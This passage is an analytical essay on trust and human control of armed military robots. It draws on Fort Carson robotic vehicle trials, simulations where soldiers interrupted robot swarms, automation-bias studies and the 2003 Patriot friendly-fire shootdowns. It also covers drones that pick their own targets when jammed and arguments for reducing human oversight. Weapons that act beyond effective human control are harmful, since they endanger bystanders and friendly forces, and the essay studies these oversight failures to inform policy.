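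Control also replaces trust only in the function that the person controls. The soldier on the road controls the trigger but judges from the robot's camera images and labels, and so still has to trust that they are accurate. RUSI asks whether a human decision to kill involves more human agency than a machine's if algorithms have already sifted and interpreted the data it is based on.

This definition of trust may not suit robots, because Mayer and colleagues apply it to parties that people perceive as acting with a will of their own, and a tracked vehicle may not seem to have one. RUSI avoids the problem by counting positive expectations of an AI's behaviour as trust, whatever its motives. But even by RUSI's definition, an approval button gives a soldier who understands it no reason to trust the robot more. The button limits the harm from the robot's mistakes, so the soldier has less to fear,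 but it doesn't make the robot any better at telling a farmer from a fighter.

### Two replies

The first reply is that people can trust the human and the machine as a team. Troops asleep near the road can't stop the gun themselves, and they may die if it fires at them or fails to fire at an attacker. If they sleep soundly because a good operator is on duty, they are willing to be vulnerable without any control of their own. This is trust by Mayer and colleagues' definition, and the operator's control helped to produce it.

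This reply changes what people are said to trust. The troops may sleep soundly because they trust the sergeant with the tablet, even if they think the robot is unreliable. Their sound sleep therefore doesn't support the claim that people trust the robot.

The second reply is that supervised use gives people experience with the machine, which can lead them to trust it. The driving instructor's brake pedal makes the first lesson safe enough to hold. If he hardly touches it in twenty lessons, he may be willing to ride with the student in a car without one. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, described a similar benefit from its Squad X experiments with US Marines at Twentynine Palms, California. Using the technology let the Marines see what it could do and, "more specifically, what it can't do".

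On this reply, control affects trust indirectly by giving people a chance to observe the robot, and what they observe raises or lowers their trust. Supervising a bad robot should therefore make soldiers trust it less. Soldiers also have to let the robot act without correcting it sometimes, because a soldier who corrects the steering at every bend never learns whether the robot would have made the turn.

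Experience may not carry over to new situations either. *The Limits of Trust in Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a set of slides by Roff and Danks from the mid-2010s, distinguishes knowing what a system will do, which helps in familiar contexts, from knowing why it will do it, which people need in new ones. Fifty quiet nights on the same road can teach a soldier what a system will do but may teach little about why. A soldier who loses the radio link during an unfamiliar kind of attack would want to know both.

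### Taking the controls away

The views imply different outcomes once the controls are removed. Suppose one platoon spends a month approving the shots of a robot that identifies targets well, while another only reads about the robot. The army then lets both platoons' robots fire without approval.

If control merely takes the place of trust, the month of supervision should make no difference. Both platoons would rely on what they have read and on their general readiness to trust, which Mayer and colleagues call propensity. They would be equally likely to switch the gun off or keep well away from it. If supervised experience builds trust, the first platoon should let the gun work more often than the second. A third platoon that had spent the month stopping its robot from shooting farmers should be the least willing to let it work.

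The idea that troops trust the team doesn't help to choose between these predictions. Once the operator stops approving shots, the team they trusted no longer exists, so they may well become less willing to rely on the robot. The view that control replaces trust also predicts this. The two views differ mainly in what they call the troops' attitude before the change, and no experiment can settle that.

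Surveys suggest that trust falls as robots become more independent. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports a questionnaire in which Australian officer cadets were less willing to deploy beside a robot the more independent it was. But none of the cadets had supervised the robots they were asked about.

### Armed robots at Fort Carson

The US Army tested real armed robots at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, in the first phase of its Soldier Operational Experiment. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* reports that twelve soldiers from one platoon took part. Eight were operators and gunners of robotic combat vehicles (RCVs), which they controlled from inside a modified armoured vehicle called the Mission Enabling Technology Demonstrator (MET-D). The other four crewed the MET-D. All twelve practised in simulation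 and then on the actual vehicles before the exercises.

People therefore had a great deal of control. The RCVs could drive themselves, but operators could also drive them by hand.

Evaluators scored the live-fire gunnery by the Army's standard for crewed vehicles, which is based on how quickly a crew deals with its targets. A crew needs at least 70 points out of 100 to qualify in an engagement. Of the four RCV crews with scores for seven engagements each, two qualified in all seven, one in six and one in three, for a total of 23 out of 28. Their point totals were 689, 685, 600 and 299 out of a possible 700. (The paper gives the best crew's total as 684, but that crew's seven scores add up to 689, which also matches the printed average.) The weakest crew was the least experienced, and was slow to identify and destroy targets.

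The soldiers also filled in three questionnaires. One was about the systems that helped them see their surroundings, such as 360-degree cameras. Another, for the RCV crews only, was about the robotic vehicle. The third had thirteen questions about operating the RCV and its technology during gunnery.

| Average rating | RCV operators | RCV gunners | MET-D operators | MET-D gunners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
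| Trust in cameras and similar systems (0–100) | 25.9 | 50.6 | 52.3 | 42.9 |
| Vehicle's intelligence (1–7) | 2.14 | 3.50 | – | – |
| Vehicle's safety (1–7) | 1.86 | 3.67 | – | – |
| Vehicle's trustworthiness (1–7) | 1.57 | 3.50 | – | – |
| Vehicle's autonomous capability (1–7) | 1.43 | 2.00 | – | – |
| Gunnery questionnaire (1–5) | 2.97 | 3.34 | 2.15 | 2.66 |

The vehicle's average ratings were all below the neutral score of 4. Operators rated it lower than gunners did on all four questions, and both groups rated its autonomous capability lowest. Only a handful of people took part, and they disagreed widely, with standard deviations above 30 on the 100-point scale. The differences between roles may therefore be partly chance.

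The researchers suggest several reasons why soldiers did so much by hand and were slow to adopt the technology. The vehicles were at an early stage of development and completely new to their users. Soldiers worried about safety and reliability, displays had technical faults, and the systems may not have made clear what was wrong when they failed. The RCV's speed was also limited in autonomous mode, partly for safety, so an operator in a hurry could have had good reason to drive by hand even while trusting the software completely.

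The Fort Carson results count against the claim that human control is enough for trust. The crews had control, most of them shot well, and they still didn't much trust the vehicle. That would make sense if control lets people get a job done with a machine they distrust. In transcripts of four gunnery runs, words about seeing, hearing and other perception made up roughly 6 to 8 per cent of what crews said, compared with about 2.7 per cent in ordinary communication. The lowest-scoring run had about 4 per cent. Four runs can't establish much, but they also suggest that people did much of the looking and talking that good gunnery required.

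Every crew had control of its robots, so the results don't rule out an effect of control on trust. Ratings might have been even lower if the robots had chosen when to fire. The results also fit the idea that people learn from supervised use, since the operators may have learned that the vehicle had faults.

Anyone who controls a vehicle from inside another one has to depend on cameras and similar systems, but the operators trusted these very little, giving them an average score of 25.9. Driving by hand replaced trust in the robot's steering but still left the operators dependent on this equipment.

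The gunners thought poorly of the vehicle's ability to drive itself, though they had never used it, which complicates the idea that trust grows from experience. The researchers suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If so, one soldier's bad experience with a robot can lower the trust of a whole crew, including people who have never operated it.

Researchers from the same Army laboratory got a more encouraging result in a simulation. The U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* (2020) reports that crew members and AI agents showed trust and cohesion while working together. The results may differ because a simulated vehicle need not have the faulty displays and slow autonomous driving that soldiers encountered at Fort Carson.

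### Soldiers who kept interrupting

In another set of simulations, soldiers commanded robots that could do far more by themselves. The System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU) programme, run by DARPA and the Army, simulated a company of 200 to 300 soldiers with swarms of drones and ground robots. At a 2020 Army conference, an expert on the programme described what happened, as Sydney Freedberg reported in Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash*.

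The designers wanted robot swarms that soldiers could send on a mission and then leave alone. Each swarm would organise itself, recognise threats and targets, and deal with them. But when real soldiers took charge of the simulated swarms, the expert said, "the humans constantly want to interrupt them".

The article describes three costs of close control:

- *Speed.* If the robot has to send a picture and wait for a person to look at it and press a button, an enemy machine that needs no approval can shoot first.
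- *Dependence on the network.* A robot that needs permission can't act when it can't ask. Asking properly may mean sending clear pictures or video, which is hard when the enemy is jamming the signal and bombing transmitters.
- *Narrower tactics.* A robot that constantly takes orders does only what people think of. AI systems that learn by trial and error over thousands or millions of games sometimes find strong moves that no human had considered, though most of their odd ideas fail.

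The second and third costs come from general reasoning, supported by experience with networks and games such as chess and Go. The article gives no SESU data on how often soldiers interrupted, how many seconds they lost or which tactics they missed. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* went further and reported that interruptions slowed units so much that they lost to companies with less human involvement. In the original article, the expert predicts that in war "we're going to lose" if people slow AI down to human speed, but the article doesn't report this as a result of the simulations.

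The simulations also made autonomy look easier than it is. Breaking Defense notes that AI could manage the swarm's job only in a radically simplified world, and that Pentagon policy at the time would not have allowed it in the real world. Although interrupting a robot that performs well in a simulation may waste time, interrupting a real robot with the same orders in 2020 might have saved someone's life.

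Still, the soldiers' behaviour fits the objection. Being able to intervene didn't make them comfortable enough to leave the robots alone. Their behaviour would support the view that supervision builds trust if they interrupted less as they saw the robots do well. The article doesn't say whether they did, so the habit of interrupting may have faded after a week or never faded.

An older panellist told a story in favour of fading. When his colleagues got their first digital calculator in the 1970s, they checked its answers on a slide rule for months before they accepted it. But they could check a calculator one sum at a time, against a tool they already trusted. No one can check an AI's constant calculations this way, and a soldier often won't find out whether a robot's unusual route was clever or lucky.

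The panel's enthusiasm for reducing human control also has critics. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who opposes autonomous weapons, thinks the research points to a slippery slope, where partial human oversight will disappear almost immediately under the pressure of war. His objection is compatible with the finding that soldiers interrupt the robots. If close control slows a unit down, an army that believes slower units lose has a motive to remove the controls, whether or not its soldiers trust the robots.

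### More than distrust, and more than control

Interruptions are only indirect evidence about trust. A platoon commander may interrupt a trusted sergeant because the plan has changed. People also rely on things they don't trust. The robotics researcher Kate Devitt gives the example of online services that people keep using because the benefits are too good to give up. A soldier might likewise leave a distrusted robot alone because there are four others to watch.

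People may also intervene because working beside an autonomous machine feels wrong. Galliott (2018), in *The soldier’s tolerance for autonomous systems*, criticises military leaders for treating the relationship between soldiers and robots as a matter of trust that engineers can largely solve. He argues that engineering is only part of the challenge. *Autonomous Systems and Technology Resistance*, a later article in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, distinguishes tolerance from both trust and acceptance. Tolerance there means resilience to an uncanny sense of isolation and displacement that autonomous machines can cause.

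The same controls could affect tolerance and trust differently. A soldier might believe that the gun identifies targets better than any human and still hate lying next to it at night because it decides for itself. A stop button could make this easier to bear without changing how reliable the soldier thinks the gun is. A questionnaire with a single question about trust could easily record the soldier's relief as trust.

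RUSI also looks beyond engineering, but it rejects more control as the answer. The usual way to make military AI acceptable has been to insist on "meaningful human control". RUSI considers this inadequate now that AI is spreading and improving so quickly, and argues that closer oversight of the technology won't prevent people from misusing it. RUSI thinks putting people first means rethinking what they contribute. Commanders should understand their AI systems well enough to work with them and challenge them, and armed forces should experiment more in training and adapt their headquarters and careers.

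Its argument concerns AI that helps commanders make decisions, so it applies to the robot on the road only by analogy. It also builds on a report by QinetiQ, a defence company that makes a robotic combat vehicle and so benefits commercially if armies accept such machines. The analogy is still useful. If soldiers interrupt a robot because they don't understand it, adding another approval step gives them one more decision to make about a machine they don't understand. Training them to recognise when the robot misidentifies something would make their existing control more useful.

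RUSI doesn't treat trust and control as strict opposites, either. It accepts that human oversight may sometimes be the only protection against a biased or inscrutable system, and says that people may trust a system more when they can adjust its autonomy. Adjustable autonomy is a better version of the claim's first ground, human control, because a soldier who can give the robot a little more freedom and later take it back can learn how it behaves with that freedom, unlike a soldier who approves everything it does.

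### After 2020

Robots have improved since Fort Carson, so the crews' low ratings are weak evidence of how far soldiers would trust a current machine. Later exercises have used many more robots. Army Times' *The robots are coming* reports that the US Army used large numbers of robots and sensors at Project Convergence in Fort Irwin, California, in March 2024. The equipment included air and ground robots with interchangeable payloads, tethered drones and a decoy that gave off false signals. The Army planned to use its 2025 funding to turn more concepts into prototypes that soldiers could evaluate in exercises.

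An exercise could test whether control produces trust by recording how often soldiers take over from the same robot in their first and fourth weeks, then reducing their control for a day while the robot uses blank ammunition. If soldiers who have supervised the robot let it work while newcomers keep switching it off, supervision has probably taught the first group to trust it. The number of robots in use can't settle the question, and neither can the Ukrainian robots that held front-line positions in 2025, because people operated them throughout.

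## When human supervision fails

An operator who has learned to trust a robot may watch it less closely. This is a problem for people who trust the robot because the operator is watching it. Troops sleeping nearby, for example, rely on the operator to notice a wrong decision and stop it in time. Whether their trust is justified depends on how often the operator does so.

### What a supervisor is worth

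In an invented example, a robot proposes 1,000 actions, of which 5 per cent are wrong. Its supervisor blocks 40 per cent of the wrong actions and 2 per cent of the correct ones.

| | Goes ahead | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct actions | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Total | 961 | 39 | 1,000 |

Supervision cuts wrong actions from 5 per cent of proposals to 3 per cent. But the supervisor also wrongly blocks 1.9 per cent of proposals, so nearly half of the 39 vetoes are mistakes.

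Whether the supervisor is worth having depends on what the wrong actions and mistaken vetoes lead to. If a wrong action means shooting a farmer and a mistaken veto means a short delay, the supervisor is well worth having. If the vetoed shots would have stopped attackers from reaching the sleeping troops, the benefit is much less clear. In either case, a soldier who hears that "a human approves every shot" might not guess that the supervisor fails to stop 30 of the 50 wrong ones.

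The supervisor also becomes less useful as the robot improves. Good vetoes outnumber bad ones only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*b*, where *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong proposals the supervisor catches, and *b* is the share of correct proposals the supervisor blocks. With the numbers above, good and bad vetoes are equal when the robot is wrong about 4.8 per cent of the time. If the robot is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the same supervisor would stop 4 wrong actions in 1,000 proposals and block about 20 correct ones.

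That calculation assumes the supervisor still catches 40 per cent of errors when they are rare. But people who rarely see a machine make mistakes tend to get worse at catching them.

### Fading attention

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Army air defences for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains what happens to people whose job changes from operating a machine to monitoring it.

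A person monitoring an automated system has less to do from moment to moment but often more to watch, because automated systems tend to have more components. Watching for something rare is hard mental work. Each uneventful shift makes the next check seem less necessary, so the monitor skips a few, and nothing bad happens. When the machine does something strange, the monitor has lost track of the situation and must work out what is going on before deciding whether to step in. Hawley says people in this position notice problems later and take longer to act. Over the long term, they may also lose the skill to take over, since they rarely practise it.

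In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it's unrealistic to expect people to stay highly vigilant for that long. He also argues that an automated weapon is in practice fully automated if its crew is poorly trained.

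If a robot's gun fires unless somebody presses "stop", a soldier who isn't paying attention provides no protection. A gun that needs approval won't fire until the soldier acts, but the soldier can still approve a shot without thinking.

### Accepting the machine's answer

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the two forms of automation bias errors of omission and errors of commission. A soldier makes an error of omission by failing to look for an attacker because the robot hasn't marked one. An error of commission would be approving an attack on a farmer because the robot has marked him as a target.

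Human supervision can become more likely to fail as a machine becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for anyone who trusts a robot because a human supervises it. The supervisor protects them by doubting the robot, but has less reason to doubt it the longer it performs well.

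Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people accept a machine's advice about a military target. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, China and Russia. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with time limits of ten or seven seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. Once they had answered, an adviser usually recommended an answer, and they could stick with their own or switch. The researchers randomly varied three things about the adviser:

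- whether it was an AI algorithm or a human analyst;
- whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing them;
- whether its advice was correct.

In some rounds no advice came, and the first answer stood.

Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The researchers scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

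Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than 2 percentage points, while making the task harder raised it by 3.5 points. Participants followed well-tested human analysts more often than well-tested AI. When the advisers were still being tested, participants followed the AI more often, so people seem more willing to give the benefit of the doubt to partly tested software than to a partly trained person.

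Switching isn't the same as automation bias, though, since it includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also did little better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct rounds out of five when guessing would have got 2.5. Someone who is practically guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser with extensive testing. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to advice than of how often deferring does harm. The low figure for people with the most AI background also rests on few participants, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

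Supervisors can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In the invented example, this would be one of the mistakes a supervisor adds.

### Too many requests

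Suppose, in another invented example, that ten robots each send the same supervisor one request a minute, and that each request takes eight seconds to decide. Every minute brings 80 seconds of work, so the backlog grows by 2.5 requests a minute. After ten minutes, 25 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait more than three minutes for an answer.

If the robots can't act without approval, they sit idle during an attack. If they act unless someone stops them, a quarter of their proposals go ahead unreviewed. With the error and catch rates from the first example, this would raise wrong actions from 3 per cent of proposals to 3.5 per cent, even if the supervisor reviewed the rest as carefully as before.

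The supervisor could instead spend only six seconds on each decision. At that pace, the supervisor would just keep up, with no time to rest or think about a difficult case, and would probably catch fewer errors.

On these figures a supervisor could handle seven robots, using 56 seconds of every minute, if their requests arrived evenly. But seven robots guarding the same road may send no requests all night and then all send them at once when somebody attacks. A limit based on average workload will therefore fail when the decisions matter most. Operators in the British trials of 2016 managed four or five systems, and even those were undemanding.

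### When jamming cuts the link

Even an alert supervisor with plenty of time cannot stop a machine if the order never reaches it. Electronic jamming has made this a common problem in Ukraine. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones there are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control.

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone will do when it loses contact with its operator. It could land or fly home, which is safest for bystanders but lets the enemy defeat the drone just by jamming it. It could continue towards a target the operator had already selected, but then nobody could call off the attack if a child walked into the road. Or it could search for a target by itself, as the drones in Semafor's report can. In that case, the last human decision about the attack is to launch the drone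 and let it search.

An operator could control a drone for nine-tenths of its flight and still have no say in what it hits.

There is much less evidence of how well these drones perform on their own than of their existence. Semafor gives no hit rates for 2025 or 2026 and no count of attacks on the wrong target. Both figures are necessary, because a drone that hits nearly everything it aims at may still aim at the wrong things. Drones that had lost contact would also need separate figures, since success with an operator's help is weak evidence that a drone can succeed alone. Such data will be hard to collect, because a drone that explodes while its link is jammed can't send back pictures of what it hit.

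The use of these drones shows that armed forces will rely on autonomy when they would otherwise lose the drone. They may do so without trusting the autonomy much.

### Patriot in 2003

The best-documented case of failed supervision comes from the US Army's Patriot, a radar-guided system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode (human-in-the-loop control), it can't fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode (human-on-the-loop control), it fires unless an operator stops it.

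Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the software for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. At that height, there was little that could be mistaken for a warhead. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to misidentify. When the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

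In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an interception, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with the results, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped. Hawley warned in 1992 that relying on automatic mode would lead to trouble, but the Army reduced the training and experience of its crews.

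#### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and fired in self-defence, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

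The Tornado's equipment for identifying it as friendly had failed. FlightGlobal reported that the aircrew probably didn't know, because the equipment seemed to be working. The Patriot crew was inexperienced and lacked direct communications, according to a press report republished by the AI Incident Database.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, as DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. The British inquiry agreed that the immediate cause was a misidentification by a battery following its self-defence rules, but a minister told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Hansard (2004) records the statement). The inquiry's list of contributory factors included:

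- the broad criteria by which Patriot classified something as an anti-radiation missile;
- the rules of engagement for such missiles;
- firing doctrine and crew training;
- the battery's autonomous operation;
- the Tornado's identification equipment and Patriot's procedures for using such equipment;
- the routing of aircraft and control of the airspace.

"Autonomous" here seems to mean that the battery was operating independently of its headquarters, not that the machine chose to fire, since FlightGlobal's report connects the word with the battery's communications. Central Command's account suggests that people made the decision to fire. If so, human approval failed because they had little information except the machine's mistaken label and believed they had only moments to live.

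#### The F-18

After Patriot shot down a Tornado jet, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. Units left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready.

About ten days later, electromagnetic interference caused the radar to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either didn't know this would happen or forgot under pressure. The Patriot missile then used its own seeker to look for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

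The commanders relied on a human decision as their safeguard, but it failed because the person who made the decision misunderstood what the machine would do next. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

#### Whose failure?

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, two of which hit friendly aircraft. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that in another incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed the Patriot's radar in response. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, nonetheless called the system a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles.

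The panel also concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. It blamed poor identification systems and a failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Its report called the problem "not exactly a surprise", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

Hawley agrees that the accidents were predictable, but his diagnosis makes a larger human role look less promising. The Army trusted the system naively, didn't prepare crews to oversee it and didn't accept that supervising a nearly autonomous weapon is a different job from operating one. The software gave operators few chances to influence a decision short of stopping it altogether. Hawley calls the result the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. The machine isn't reliable enough to work without people,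 but it does so much that people struggle to step in competently when needed.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more weight on flaws in how militaries buy and develop software, using both the Patriot shootdowns and the *Vincennes* as evidence. He also cites the 2017 collision of the USS *John McCain*, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Hawley similarly complains that Patriot's successors reach their main tests when it's too late to redesign much. These explanations are compatible, because even a good crew will eventually make a fatal mistake with a display or mode that is confusing enough.

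Before the 2003 war, Patriot seemed to offer both grounds for trust, since people supervised it and the Army believed it had proved itself against Scuds. But the Army's trust wasn't deserved in the conditions of that war. It also weakened supervision, because crews who had learned that the system was reliable had little reason to question its labels.

### The September 2026 hearing

Concern about nominal human checks was raised in Congress again on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

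Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses claimed human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helps to make. What happened with Patriot makes this plausible, but the claim is a warning and doesn't show that any particular check has failed.

It's better established that targeting has become much faster. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, US software that combines data from many sources to help identify targets. Before 2026, 20 people in one Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed over 2,000. In this year's war against Iran, US forces reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took.

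Those figures don't measure how long anyone spent checking a target. Software that finds and sorts information quickly could give people more time to think about each decision, or commanders could use the time saved to attack more targets. Kahn and colleagues think initial reports about Lavender, an Israeli system for generating targets in Gaza, were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. They attribute its use to the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

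A week after the hearing, Briseño (2026), in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*, reported that Democratic lawmakers had written to defence officials to ask for an investigation. They were concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations. These concerns are not findings from an investigation.

Maven and Lavender recommend targets but are not robots, since neither moves or fires anything. A person who approves a recommended target may still be subject to automation bias or have too little time, like the soldier with the tablet. But a lost connection only stops a targeting program's recommendations from arriving, whereas it leaves an armed drone in the air with a warhead.

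### Repairing supervision

People who favour human control can reply that these cases show bad supervision, which armies can improve. Trainers can show operators the machine's mistakes, designers can build displays that encourage checking, and commanders can limit how many robots one person supervises. Armies can also give supervisors real power to refuse.

The best evidence concerns training and comes from the West Point experiment with 236 cadets. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave them the aircraft task and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, against 9.0 per cent for the survey group. In the trials where the AI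 was wrong, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser had been extensively tested, which is how calibrated trust should work. Extensive testing made little difference to the young members of the public.

The comparison can't show that training made the difference. The researchers did not randomly assign people to West Point, and they surveyed the public in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right, compared with the public's 52 per cent.

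Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in about 44 per cent of trials, as often as the public did. That figure probably includes many trials in which the cadet was right the first time and had nothing to change. The researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 trials they analysed are close to the roughly 524 easier rounds in which cadets should have received any AI advice.

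The experiment didn't test errors of omission, and most cadets finished in about 12 minutes, so it can't show whether education helps late in a long, quiet watch. Hawley's experience with Patriot is less encouraging. After 2003 the Army added scenarios like the shootdowns to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Yet as of 2017, similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the planned scenario. Hawley thought that training was still too short and that soldiers changed jobs before they became proficient. He wanted crews to practise on difficult cases and learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely.

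Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective interface designs against automation bias get people to engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort can increase misplaced trust. A display that prompts the soldier to say what the marked person is carrying before it shows the robot's label would follow this advice, though it would take extra time.

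Hawley's laboratory has proposed a more radical design. R&D World's *New Study Challenges Long-Accepted Views on Human-Autonomy Interaction* (2017), a press release from the laboratory, describes a system that treats the human as "a special class of sensor" and weights input from the human and the machine by their abilities in the situation. Because people's performance varies with fatigue and attention, the system can try to detect and limit their errors as well as the machine's. The laboratory reports that this significantly improved joint performance in simulations but gives no figures. It also says the design keeps the human as the central authority, but that would be difficult to guarantee with an armed robot. A machine that gives less weight to a tired soldier's judgment might also discount the soldier's order to stop.

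The claim that workload limits supervision needs less experimental support, since no training lets a person make 80 seconds' worth of decisions in a minute. A commander can assign fewer robots to each person, or let the robots do more for themselves when the supervisor is busy. But assigning fewer robots to each person requires more people, and the Army wants robots partly to reduce the number of people it needs.

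Patriot also provides a crude test of the power to refuse. After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but it didn't fire at anything else either. In terms of the 1,000 proposals, the Air Force blocked all of them, both wrong and correct. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission, and that luckily no more came.

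## How reliable full autonomy can be shown

Supervisors miss errors, run out of time and lose their radio links, so an army may prefer a robot that needs no supervisor. The claim's second ground for trust, a proven record of full autonomy, applies to such a robot. But an army can easily mistakenly think it has that proof, as happened with the Patriot missile system.

Anyone who calls full autonomy assured should be able to say what the robot does, under what conditions, how often it fails and how they would notice if that changed. Getting there takes seven steps:

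1. Define the task and the operating envelope.
2. Set a tolerable failure rate.
3. Run the software in simulation.
4. Run it on the real processor and hardware.
5. Hold field trials with the people who will use the robot.
6. Add a simpler controller, which engineers can check thoroughly, to limit what the robot does while it is running.
7. Keep monitoring the robot after the army fields it.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises combining evidence from many sources in one assurance case, since no single method supplies enough.

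### What counts as a failure

"Guard the road" is too vague to test. A testable version might be "Between dusk and dawn, in dry weather, on this two-kilometre stretch, fire at anyone who carries a weapon past the marker posts, and at nobody else." The Department of Defense finds that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, subjective or untestable. One of its remedies is task-based certification. Testers approve a system for particular tasks, much as armies qualify soldiers for particular jobs, so a robot could be certified to drive but not to fire.

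An autonomous sentry gun can fail by shooting a harmless person or by letting an attacker through, and each type of error needs its own maximum rate. A single reliability figure can make a useless gun look reliable. If 999 of every 1,000 people who pass are harmless and the other is an attacker, a gun that never fires is right 99.9 per cent of the time but stops no attackers.

The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, is one guide to how rarely an autonomous robot must shoot harmless people. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) summarises the standard, which ranks hazards by how severe they are and how likely they are during the life of the equipment. A death is "catastrophic", and a catastrophic hazard that is likely to occur at some time in that life is a high risk, the highest category. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 harmless people during its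 service and has a one in 1,000 chance of shooting each of them. The chance that it shoots at least one is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent, which puts it in the highest risk category even though its error rate would look excellent in a test report. If the chance for each person is one in 10,000, the chance that it shoots at least one is still nearly 10 per cent.

Testers could instead compare the robot with a human sentry, who might also shoot a farmer by mistake. The Department of Defense recommends such human benchmarks but acknowledges that suitable ones may not exist.

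### From simulation to orbit

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, took one autonomous system through most of these steps. They wanted to close what they call the "trust gap", where people won't trust a system without extensive tests but won't allow those tests until they trust it.

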